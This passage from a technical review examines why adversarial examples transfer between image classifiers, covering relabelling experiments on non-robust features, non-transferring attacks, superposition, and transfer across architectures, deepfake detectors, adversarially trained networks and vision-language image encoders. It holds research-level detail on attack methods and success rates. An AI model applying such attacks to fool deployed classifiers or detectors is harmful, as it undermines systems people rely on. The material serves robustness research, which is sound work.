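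One possible explanation is that a gradient describes the slope at a single point, while the position of a boundary depends on the total change along the way. Suppose that each network's gradient has a shared part of length 1, which is the same everywhere, and a private part of length 7, which points in a new direction every 0.1 units. If all these parts are perpendicular, two networks' gradients have a cosine of $1/50 = 0.02$. An attacker moves the image in a straight line along the source model's initial gradient:

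| Distance moved | Change in source model's score | Change in target model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

Over the first 0.1 units, the source model's score changes 50 times as much as the target's. After that, the source's private part no longer helps the attack, and both scores change at the same rate. By 10 units, the source's score has changed only 1.5 times as much in total. Random noise of length 10 would typically change either score by much less, because so little of it lies along the shared part. In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, the noise's component along that part would be only about 0.026 units long.

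This is only an illustration, but it fits several observations. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, tiny perturbations seldom transferred, while large ones usually did. In the plane they mapped, only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong answers inside the correct region. In another case, they moved a photograph along VGG-16's gradient, and ResNet-152 gave wrong answers over four separate stretches, with right answers in between. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of source and target models may diverge further during an attack with many steps. Such an attack keeps following the part of the source model's gradient that the target model doesn't share, which may be why extra steps can make transfer worse.

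The evidence that boundaries align on ImageNet is limited, though. The map covers one photograph and two of its roughly 150,000 dimensions.

Small similarities between gradients still seem to matter. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) trained networks to have gradients less aligned with those of a reference network, and fewer attacks transferred on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks transferred better between models with more similar gradients. But transfer often got worse as the source model trained longer, even though the gradients stayed about as similar, so other factors must contribute.

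A weaker version of the linear account is therefore still plausible. Networks may share a broad linear trend, along which many small pixel changes add up, while differing in finer detail. Researchers have not agreed on this or any other version. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists similar boundaries, similar gradients and overlapping adversarial subspaces as separate explanations of transfer.

### Leaving the right class and reaching a wrong one

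An example fools a model as soon as any wrong class overtakes the correct one. Which wrong class the model gives depends on how the wrong classes' scores compare with each other. Suppose that two models classify a cat, and that a perturbation of size $t$ changes their scores as follows:

| Class | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | $5 - 2t$ | $5 - 2t$ |
| Dog | $3 + t$ | $3 + t$ |
| Truck | $1 + 3t$ | $1 + 2t$ |

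Both models switch from "cat" to "dog" at $t = 2/3$. At $t = 1.5$, however, A predicts "truck" and B still predicts "dog". Their boundaries around the correct class are identical in this direction, but they make different mistakes.

Similarly, in the plane that Liu and colleagues mapped, the first wrong class that all three ResNets reached along VGG-16's gradient was "orange". Far from the photograph, the classes differed between networks, even among the ResNets. Even when two networks have similar boundaries, an attacker can design perturbations that send them to different wrong classes, as Waseda and colleagues' perturbations usually did.

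Most of the evidence in this section concerns only whether a model is fooled, not which wrong class it predicts. Tramèr and colleagues' distances don't show which class lies beyond the boundary, and their tests with 3s and 7s allow only one wrong class. The reference-classifier hypothesis does predict the wrong class, but Goodfellow and colleagues tested that prediction only on MNIST.

Liu and colleagues' attacks on several ImageNet networks provide some evidence about particular classes. They mapped another plane, along a perturbation that made four networks give a class chosen in advance. The four networks' regions for that class lined up well. ResNet-101, which the attack had not used, had a smaller region for the same class, with almost the same centre.

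## Do adversarial perturbations carry features that several models have learned?

Perturbations from standard attacks carry at least some features that several models have learned. A network trained on images that match their labels only through an adversarial perturbation can learn to classify ordinary photographs. It could not do this if the perturbations contained only accidents of another network's training. But attackers can also build perturbations that fool one network, rarely fool others, and contain nothing useful for a new network to learn.

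### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that models are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$:

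- A feature is useful if it goes with the correct label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$.
- A useful feature is robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation within the limit, so that $\mathbb{E}[\min_\delta y f(x+\delta)] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$.
- A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

The faint pixel pattern from the previous section, which averages +0.01 per pixel in one class and −0.01 in the other, is a non-robust feature. The sum of its pixels, scaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.94. An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.02 can reduce that usefulness to −0.94. If the pixels were −1 in one class and +1 in the other, the same attack would reduce the usefulness only from 1 to 0.98.

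Ordinary training favours any useful feature, robust or not. On this account, a model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples without overfitting, because non-robust features are also useful on new data.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objected that the definition of a useful, non-robust feature is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data. For example, a number's sign has as its counterpart the rule about rational and irrational numbers from earlier in the report. The definition counts that rule as a useful, non-robust feature, although the fault lies in the rule, not the numbers. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions include features they did not intend, so the case for non-robust features in real data depends on their experiments.

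### Learning from relabelled adversarial examples

The main experiment on CIFAR-10 had five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on the ordinary training images.
2. Choose a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one on the list. Under the fixed rule, every bird becomes a cat and every deer becomes a dog.
3. Use projected gradient descent to alter each image so that the ResNet-50 gives it the new class. The Euclidean limit was 0.5, a typical change of about 2.3 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.
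4. Label each altered image with its new class. To a person, nearly all the labels now look wrong.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
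|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed new classes | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. In the restricted ImageNet, by contrast, 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, with 55% accuracy for random relabelling and 44% for fixed relabelling.

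Random relabelling makes an image's visible content unrelated to its label, so an attack towards the new class can create a slight correlation between the label and even a robust feature. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A perturbation can't reverse this feature, but it can consistently shift it slightly towards the new label, and a network can learn from that. When Ilyas and colleagues made the altered images with an adversarially trained network, which should rely little on non-robust features, a new network trained on them still reached 25.2% accuracy. Some of the 63.3% may therefore come from robust features.

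Fixed relabelling avoids this problem because an image's visible content now predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from robust features would label ordinary images of birds as cats, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The table compares how often the new networks gave ordinary test images the correct label with how often they gave them the label of the next class on the list.

| Network used to alter the images | Correct label | Next class on the list |
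|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 5.8% | 65.5% |

With images altered for an ordinary network, the new network relied more on the perturbation than on the visible animal.

### What this rules out

The linear model from earlier in the report shows why fixed relabelling is the harder test for the overfitting hypothesis. Suppose the average images of two classes are $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the source model has weights $w_1 = \mu + \eta_1$, where $\eta_1$ is noise from its own training. An attack of length $\epsilon$ moves each image along $w_1/\|w_1\|$ towards its new label. The new model's weights are the difference between the average images with the two labels.

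With random relabelling, the original classes cancel out of these averages, and the difference between the averages points exactly along $w_1$. The new model becomes a copy of the source model and is just as accurate on ordinary images, even if most of $w_1$ is noise. So high accuracy after random relabelling shows only that the perturbations contain some signal.

With fixed relabelling, the images labelled +1 come from the class that averages $-\mu$. The new weights point along

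$$v = \epsilon \, \frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|} - \mu$$

and the average score of an ordinary image from class +1 is

$$v \cdot \mu = \epsilon \, \frac{w_1 \cdot \mu}{\|w_1\|} - \|\mu\|^2$$

The new model learns the correct labels only if this quantity is positive. A noise-free model with weights $\mu$ would give the altered images from class −1 the same average score, so fixed relabelling works only when the perturbation is large enough to fool a model that has learned only the signal. As in the earlier calculation of transfer, the required size is 1.25 times the size that just fools the source model on an average image if the noise is half as long as the signal, and 10 times if the noise is three times as long.

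Networks are not linear, so these figures are only a guide. But the calculation suggests that perturbations models can learn from under fixed relabelling should also transfer between models, and that the 43.7% result is better evidence against strong overfitting than the 63.3% result.

It also helps with an objection that Eric Wallace raised in a published comment, that the new network merely distils the old one, or learns to imitate it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. They argued that it must be copying the features the old network uses, and that if those features failed on new images, the copy would fail too. This reply is correct but incomplete, because in the linear case a copy can be accurate even when the signal is a small part of what it copies.

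The experiment addresses the possibility that networks agree only because they fitted the same chance patterns in their shared training photographs. Such patterns don't help classify new photographs, so they can't explain the accuracy on test images.

### Why models would make the same mistake

If a perturbation towards "dog" adds patterns that correlate with dogs throughout the data, any model that has learned those patterns will be more likely to classify the image as a dog. Different models should therefore tend to choose the same wrong class, whereas if their errors were independent accidents, they would agree on it only by chance. Models trained on separate samples should also learn many of the same patterns, which is consistent with adversarial examples transferring between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

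Ilyas and colleagues tested the link by training five architectures on the images with fixed new classes, all altered to fool the same ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. The pattern held when they counted only targeted examples that were classified as the chosen class, so it applies to models making the same mistake, not only to errors in general. Five architectures is a small sample, though, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

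### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that avoid whatever other networks have learned. He trained a ResNet-18, $f$, to attack and ten more, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, from different initial weights. Instead of lowering only the loss on the chosen class $t$, his attack lowers

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. The added term rewards perturbations that leave the other ten networks correct. He then tried the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18, and used them to repeat the experiment with fixed new classes.

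| Attack and limit | Chosen class on attacked network | Chosen class on new network | Accuracy after training on the examples | Share given the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, maximum change 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring, maximum change 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring, Euclidean length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

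The new attack almost always worked on its source network but rarely on another network of the same design. A network trained on the examples learned to give the visible animals the wrong labels they had been assigned, and its accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both kinds of experiment on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on standard adversarial examples reached 62.0% accuracy when the new classes were random and 33.4% when they were fixed. With non-transferring examples, the accuracies were 11.3% and 7.8%.

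The table also qualifies the earlier result that networks rely more on the perturbation than on the visible animal. With the standard attack and a maximum change of 8, the new network predicted the next class more often than the correct one. Whether a network relies more on the perturbation or on the visible animal evidently depends on the attack and the training set-up.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs. They argued that removing bugs, for instance by reducing overfitting, will not make models robust as long as the models also use non-robust features. They added that the non-transferring examples support their account of transfer, since models also learn nothing from training on them. When they added these examples to their comparison of learning and transfer, the new point fell close to the existing trend.

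### What is left for overfitting

The 98.6% success rate means that, near almost every image, a network has weak spots that other networks don't share. The strong form of the overfitting hypothesis predicts this, but overfitting needn't be the cause. The eleven networks learned from the same images, so a wrong label that they all memorised would have given them a shared weak spot. The unshared ones come from something that differs between training runs, such as the initial weights. Networks with random weights are easy to fool even before any training.

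Nakkiran also gave an example in which overfitting is clearly the cause. Every image is entirely black (−1) or white (+1), apart from random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on nearly all test images. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had fitted the wrong labels, it was robust. The vulnerability arose only when the data had both pixel noise and wrong labels, much as in Tanay and Griffin's artificial images.

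Crawford and colleagues estimated how often standard attacks on CIFAR-10 exploit weak spots that other networks don't share. For each successful example, they measured how much the perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, trained the same way from different seeds, and divided this by the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means the other networks hardly respond, and a score of 1 means they respond as if the image had become a different object. The table gives the share of examples with a score below 0.1, for an ordinary ResNet-50 and for one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

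| Largest change per pixel (0–255) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At a limit of 8, a standard attack nearly always changes something that the other networks also respond to, so weak spots specific to one network matter mainly for very small perturbations. This fits the finding that the smallest perturbations seldom transfer. However, the score can't be used to distinguish real features from accidental patterns that the networks share, because all the networks trained on the same images.

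Sharpness-aware training removed many of the weak spots specific to one model but did little for overall robustness. Accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at a perturbation limit of 1 but stayed at 0.7% at a limit of 5. The smallest perturbation that changed the shared features had an average Euclidean length of 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. This is good evidence that removing model-specific weak spots is not enough to make a network robust.

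Adversarial examples that don't transfer to other models are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues altered both standard and non-transferring examples with the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes used in training the network. The network still gave the standard examples the same wrong class 95.1% of the time, but it classified 85.7% of the non-transferring ones correctly.

### Two classes in one perturbation

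Models that have learned the same features are likely to make the same mistakes, but models also make different mistakes on the same example. Waseda and colleagues suggested that one perturbation can carry patterns of two classes, such as dog and frog. Each model would then predict the class whose patterns it gives more weight.

They tested this with the perturbations described earlier, each of which makes two networks predict two randomly chosen classes, one for each network. They added these perturbations to the training images and made two labelled versions of the set, one using the classes chosen for the first network and the other using those chosen for the second. The table gives the accuracy of new networks trained on each version and tested on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

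| Networks attacked | Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Classes chosen for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | Classes chosen for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Classes chosen for one | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | Classes chosen for the other | 59.2% | 58.9% |

Seven of the eight results are far above the 10% that guessing would give, so a model can learn from the same images with either set of labels. The two ResNet-18s started from the same weights, so even very similar networks can respond to different patterns in the same image.

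The exception is the ResNet-18 that trained on the classes chosen for VGG-16. Its accuracy was 10.2%, and with 10,000 test images the 0.2-point difference from chance could easily be luck, although Waseda and colleagues count it as above chance. The training data did contain useful patterns, because a VGG-16 trained on the same images and labels reached 71.0%. The ResNet-18 may have been unable to learn the patterns that VGG-16 uses, or the training run may have failed. On STL-10, a ResNet-18 that trained on the classes chosen for VGG-16 reached 53.7%, which favours a failed run, or at least a cause specific to CIFAR-10.

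The new classes were random, so robust features may have contributed to these accuracies and to the 63.3% above. The experiment shows that two sets of patterns can coexist in one image. Because its perturbations were designed to cause different mistakes, it doesn't show that this is why ordinary attacks sometimes lead models to different classes. Waseda and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms.

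### Do the features belong to the data?

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. They altered random training images until an adversarially trained network represented each one much like some other image, then gave it that other image's label. A network trained normally on the altered images classified 85.4% of unmodified test images correctly, and 48.2% under attacks of Euclidean length 0.25. Normal training on the original images gave 4.5% under attack, and adversarial training gave 82.5%. Changing only the images made the network much more robust, so the architecture and training method can't be the whole cause of vulnerability.

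The improvement disappears under larger perturbations. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy under attack was 42.2% with a maximum change of 3 but only 2.0% with a maximum of 8, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training at 8. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which re-examines robust and non-robust features across several training paradigms, treats a gap of this kind as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead explain that their network had apparently learned non-robust features again from images meant to lack them, since most successful attacks at a limit of 8 changed features that similarly trained networks shared. They conclude that the features a model uses depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset.

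Usefulness also depends on the task. The definition above measures how well a feature correlates with the class label, so a pattern can be useful to a classifier but useless to a model trained without labels. The relabelling experiments trained only classifiers, so they can't show that the patterns carry information about images beyond the class label.

### Features in superposition

Two models can learn the same features and still not share adversarial examples, if they combine the features differently. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace such differences to superposition, the explanation that Gorton and Lewis also favour. With more features than dimensions, a network can't keep all the features' directions at right angles. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the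 network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It stays small on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up.

In an example with four classes, A to D, an input has evidence of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for them. The correct class is the one with the most evidence. A network with only two dimensions can place the classes in two opposite pairs, and its score for each class is then the evidence for that class minus the evidence for its opposite. An attacker changes each value by 0.1, to 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so A is still the correct class. The table shows how three networks score the altered input. All three classified the original correctly.

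| Opposite pairs | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–C and B–D | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | B |
| A–B and C–D | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | C |
| A–D and B–C | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | A |

An adversarial example made for the network in the top row causes the same mistake in any network with the same pairs. It causes a different mistake in the network in the middle row and doesn't fool the one in the bottom row. A network with four dimensions could score each class using only the evidence for that class, and an attacker could then change its answer only by changing which class is correct.

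Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind, with seven classes and two dimensions. They varied which inputs tended to be active together, and compared 45 pairs of networks with different seeds in each condition:

- When the inputs were independent, each network arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes came in pairs that were active together, the arrangements were partly alike, and 33% transferred.
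- When neighbouring classes in a ring tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% transferred.

In networks with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at all.

The 5% condition is an example of weak spots that are particular to one network but do not come from fitting noise. Which arrangement a network ends up with depends on its random seed, and a network can be accurate with any of them. The 98% condition shows how regularities in the data can give separately trained networks the same weak spots.

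The evidence from larger networks is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers on four sets of photographs, passing each image's representation through a narrow layer just before the output. They then tested whether the arrangement of the classes in that layer predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised accuracy on ordinary images from 58.7% to 89.3% but lowered the correlation from 0.89 to 0.16. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

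They also trained transformers on CIFAR-10 without a narrow layer and varied the penalty on large weights. Strengthening the penalty reduced the number of dimensions the representation effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Penalizing large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, may therefore increase this kind of interference, although a higher correlation alone does not mean the network is easier to fool.

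Transformers with different seeds arranged the classes in similar ways, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between their patterns of interference, which meets one condition for transfer. But these tests examined the structure of attacks on a single network, and the transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% come only from the small networks. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and suggest that it may matter most when a network has few spare dimensions.

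## How far do shared vulnerabilities extend across architectures and training methods?

Adversarial examples transfer between very different architectures, and large perturbations can even sway people who only glimpse the image. Transfer usually weakens as models become less alike, but pretraining and training data also matter, sometimes more than architecture. Adversarial training increases the overlap in the changes that models are sensitive to. A shared error is evidence that two models respond to the same pattern in the input, but not that they represent it in the same way.

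### Transfer between families of networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, using 306 pairs of source and target models. With an untargeted attack of many small steps, nearly all adversarial examples transferred between VGG networks of different depths, as they did within the ResNet and DenseNet families. Transfer to other families could be much worse.

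The perturbations in this test were as large as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the common limit of 16 out of 255. Perturbations this large could have raised all the transfer rates by damaging the images generally, but that doesn't explain why the rates were higher within families. Image size may explain part of the difference. When two networks took images of different sizes, Su and colleagues cropped the altered image or added a white border, which may have weakened some attacks between families.

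Transfer was sometimes asymmetric. Examples made for VGG-16 usually fooled Inception-v2, but those made for Inception-v2 did not transfer well to VGG-16. The two VGG networks were the best source models overall, perhaps because later designs built on their simple convolutional layers.

Adversarial examples can transfer better in one direction than the other even when both models rely on the same features. For example, in the earlier calculation, linear model A could have noise half as long as the signal and linear model B noise three times as long. If both give the image a score of 1, a perturbation of length 2 made for A fools both models, while one made for B fools only B, because most of it lies along B's own noise. The angle between the two models' weights is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict transfer on its own.

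Newer results show a similar gap between convolutional networks and transformers, but its size depends on the attack. The table gives error rates from Wang and colleagues for untargeted examples made for ResNet-50, with no pixel value changed by more than 16. GRA is a newer attack that also takes many steps.

| Target model | Type | Plain ten-step attack | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | 36.5% | 84.6% |
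| MobileNet-v2 | Convolutional | 33.6% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional | 17.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT | Transformer | 7.5% | 46.3% |
| PiT | Transformer | 11.7% | 61.9% |
| Visformer | Transformer | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Swin | Transformer | 15.7% | 70.9% |

With the plain attack, the average error rate was 29% for the convolutional networks and 12% for the transformers. GRA raised these averages to 83% and 63%. As with targeted attacks, the weaker attack missed many of the vulnerabilities the networks share. Error rates for the two types also overlap, since the plain attack did about as well on Swin, a transformer, as on Inception-v3, a convolutional network.

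### Classifiers with hand-designed features

Convolutional networks and transformers learn their features from data. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that instead used histograms of oriented gradients. This method divides a grey image into small cells and records how strong the edges in each cell are in each direction. They made adversarial examples for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and gave them to several classifiers trained on these histograms.

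Accuracy fell in every case, and Hsain and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is a fundamental property of image classification. However, they measured this accuracy on the images the classifiers had trained on. The table compares those results with their cross-validation results, which come from images held out of training. It covers their basic settings, with changes of up to 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

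| Classifier | Held-out images, unaltered | Training images, unaltered | Training images, one-step attack | Training images, ten-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |

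Overfitting makes two of the models look more vulnerable than they are, because it inflates their accuracy before the attack. The kernel support vector machine, which can learn curved boundaries, fell from 74.3% to 31.0% accuracy on images from its training set. But it classified only 33.4% of held-out images correctly, so the attack may have done little more than change the images enough that they no longer matched the training data. The same applies to the nearest-neighbour classifier.

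The linear support vector machine is better evidence because it had hardly overfitted and still lost almost 15 percentage points of accuracy under the one-step attack. With a limit of 8, accuracy fell to between 13% and 18% for all four classifiers, well below their accuracy on held-out images. So the perturbations harm classifiers with hand-designed features, but without a test using random noise of the same size, we can't tell how much of the harm comes from patterns that VGG-16 also uses.

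The one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack in every comparison. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the ten-step attack overfits to VGG-16. The size of the pixel changes could also explain the difference, since the one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed, while the ten-step attack can change many pixels by less.

### Separating architecture from training

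In most comparisons, networks from one family also share much of their training, so it is hard to say which causes the transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* varies them separately. The researchers trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of:

- six backbones (the main body of the network), three of them convolutional and three transformers;
- two kinds of pretraining, on ImageNet or on face recognition;
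- five sets of fake images, four with one type of manipulation each and one with all four types.

They then compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one respect. To measure the effect of a shared backbone, for example, they kept the pretraining and training data of the source and the target fixed. They used two attacks, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, with perturbations limited to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks. CW-EOT looks for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

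| What source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type (convolutional or transformer), with different backbones | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects were statistically significant. A shared backbone mattered most under AutoAttack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered most under CW-EOT, so whether architecture or data matters more depends on the attack. Sharing only the broad type of architecture had a small effect under both attacks.

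The pretraining effect is the most informative about shared features. Of the 870 comparisons behind it, 750 were between detectors with different backbones, which can't have the same weights. These detectors had the earlier task and its images in common, so their shared sensitivities evidently came from that earlier training and survived later training on deepfakes. Detectors that also had the same backbone presumably started from the same weights, which could explain some of their shared errors.

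It is unclear why the attacks differ. The researchers suggest that detectors with the same backbone have similar boundaries near each image, while different backbones learn overlapping features from shared data, but they measured neither. Alternatively, the random shifts and rotations in CW-EOT may remove patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. If such patterns are often specific to one backbone, the remaining patterns would come mostly from the data.

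Shared training data did not always lead to high transfer. The detectors trained on all four types of manipulation had seen all the face-editing examples, yet only 13% to 14% of CW-EOT attacks transferred between them and the face-editing detectors. For the other three types, 24% to 34% transferred. The researchers trained each of the 60 detectors only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

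Models can share many vulnerabilities even when average transfer is low. The researchers also counted how often at least one source model and one of the two attacks produced an example that fooled the target. They excluded sources that had the target's backbone or its complete training data, but allowed the same pretraining. On average, 64.5% of images could be altered to fool the target this way, compared with 7.2% and 19.5% for the two attacks averaged over all source models. An attacker would not know in advance which source to use for each image, so 64.5% is an upper bound. But it shows that most images can be altered to exploit a vulnerability that the target shares with at least one quite different detector.

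### Adversarially trained models

If adversarial training leaves different models with fewer patterns to rely on, they should become more alike. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested this in *Defense That Attacks* with ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. They made adversarial examples for four small architectures, including one transformer, and tried them on eight larger ones. The table gives the average accuracy of the target models, so lower numbers mean more transfer.

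| Source model | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Examples from adversarially trained networks transferred better to both kinds of target. The difference was largest when the target was also adversarially trained. Those targets classified roughly 59% to 69% of unaltered photographs correctly, so examples from ordinary networks lowered their accuracy by perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points, and examples from adversarially trained networks lowered it by about 50.

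The networks in this test were only slightly robust. Awad and colleagues had trained them against changes of up to 2 on the 0 to 255 scale, but attacked them with changes of up to 16. A direct attack with changes of up to 5 cut the accuracy of comparable networks to between 14% and 25%. The results therefore show only what slightly robust networks share once their defences have failed, and may not hold for strongly robust ones.

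The perturbation limit also affects how often adversarial examples transfer between models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, which warned that perturbations of 16 can damage an image in general, compares several limits. With a limit of 16, a standard attack on an adversarially trained Swin transformer fooled four ordinary networks 68% to 96% of the time, while the same attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the other three ordinary networks only 3% to 9% of the time. With a limit of 4, examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 5.6% of the time, and 0.4% transferred in the other direction, even though both models had the same architecture.

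The study also tested transfer among four adversarially trained networks, again with a limit of 4. The bold figures are for direct attacks on the source model.

| Source model | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | **32.2%** | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | **14.2%** | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | **42.0%** | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | **32.4%** |

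On average, 5.8% of examples transferred between adversarially trained networks, compared with 2.8% from an ordinary ResNet-50 to three ordinary networks. The gap is larger relative to direct attacks, which fool adversarially trained networks much less often. On these networks, a transferred attack was on average about 18% as successful as a direct attack on the same target. On the ordinary networks, which direct attacks nearly always fool, it was about 3% as successful. Adversarially trained networks therefore share more of their remaining weak spots, but most of those weak spots still differ between architectures.

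Results from vision-language models suggest that the training method matters as well. Researchers kept the language model fixed and swapped the image encoder, the part that processes the picture. They used the original CLIP encoder and three adversarially trained encoders of the same design, called FARE, SimCLIP and TeCoA. Attacks transferred between FARE and SimCLIP, which both come from unsupervised fine-tuning, were 86% to 91% as successful as direct attacks. Attacks transferred between either of them and TeCoA were 43% to 51% as successful. Attacks from the original encoder almost never worked on the other three, so a shared design was not enough for attacks to transfer.

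Transfer was much higher, at 80.4% on average, for defences that clean an image before classification. But every system in that test passed the cleaned image to the same ResNet-50, so the result mainly shows that a perturbation can survive several kinds of cleaning. It provides little evidence about whether separately trained classifiers share features.

Awad and colleagues think robust models share weak spots because they respond to whole objects instead of fine texture. In their example, the pixels that contributed most to one adversarially trained network's answer lay on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while in the ordinary version of the network they lay on feathers and patches of background. The explanation is plausible but rests on a few pictures. A large perturbation that changes parts of the object might also fool a model simply by making the picture harder to recognise.

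### Near-zero similarity between ordinary models

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also reports that similarity in adversarial sensitivity is close to zero between ordinary networks but positive between adversarially trained ones. The study's measure does not record whether an attack succeeds or which wrong class a model gives, so this result need not contradict the evidence that ordinary models often make the same mistakes.

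The measure starts from a sensitivity map of an unaltered image. For each pixel value, the map contains +1 if raising the value would raise the loss, −1 if it would lower the loss, and 0 if the slope is below a small threshold. The similarity of two maps is the cosine of the angle between them. Because the entries are only −1, 0 and +1, this equals

$$\frac{\text{agreements} - \text{disagreements}}{\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}$$

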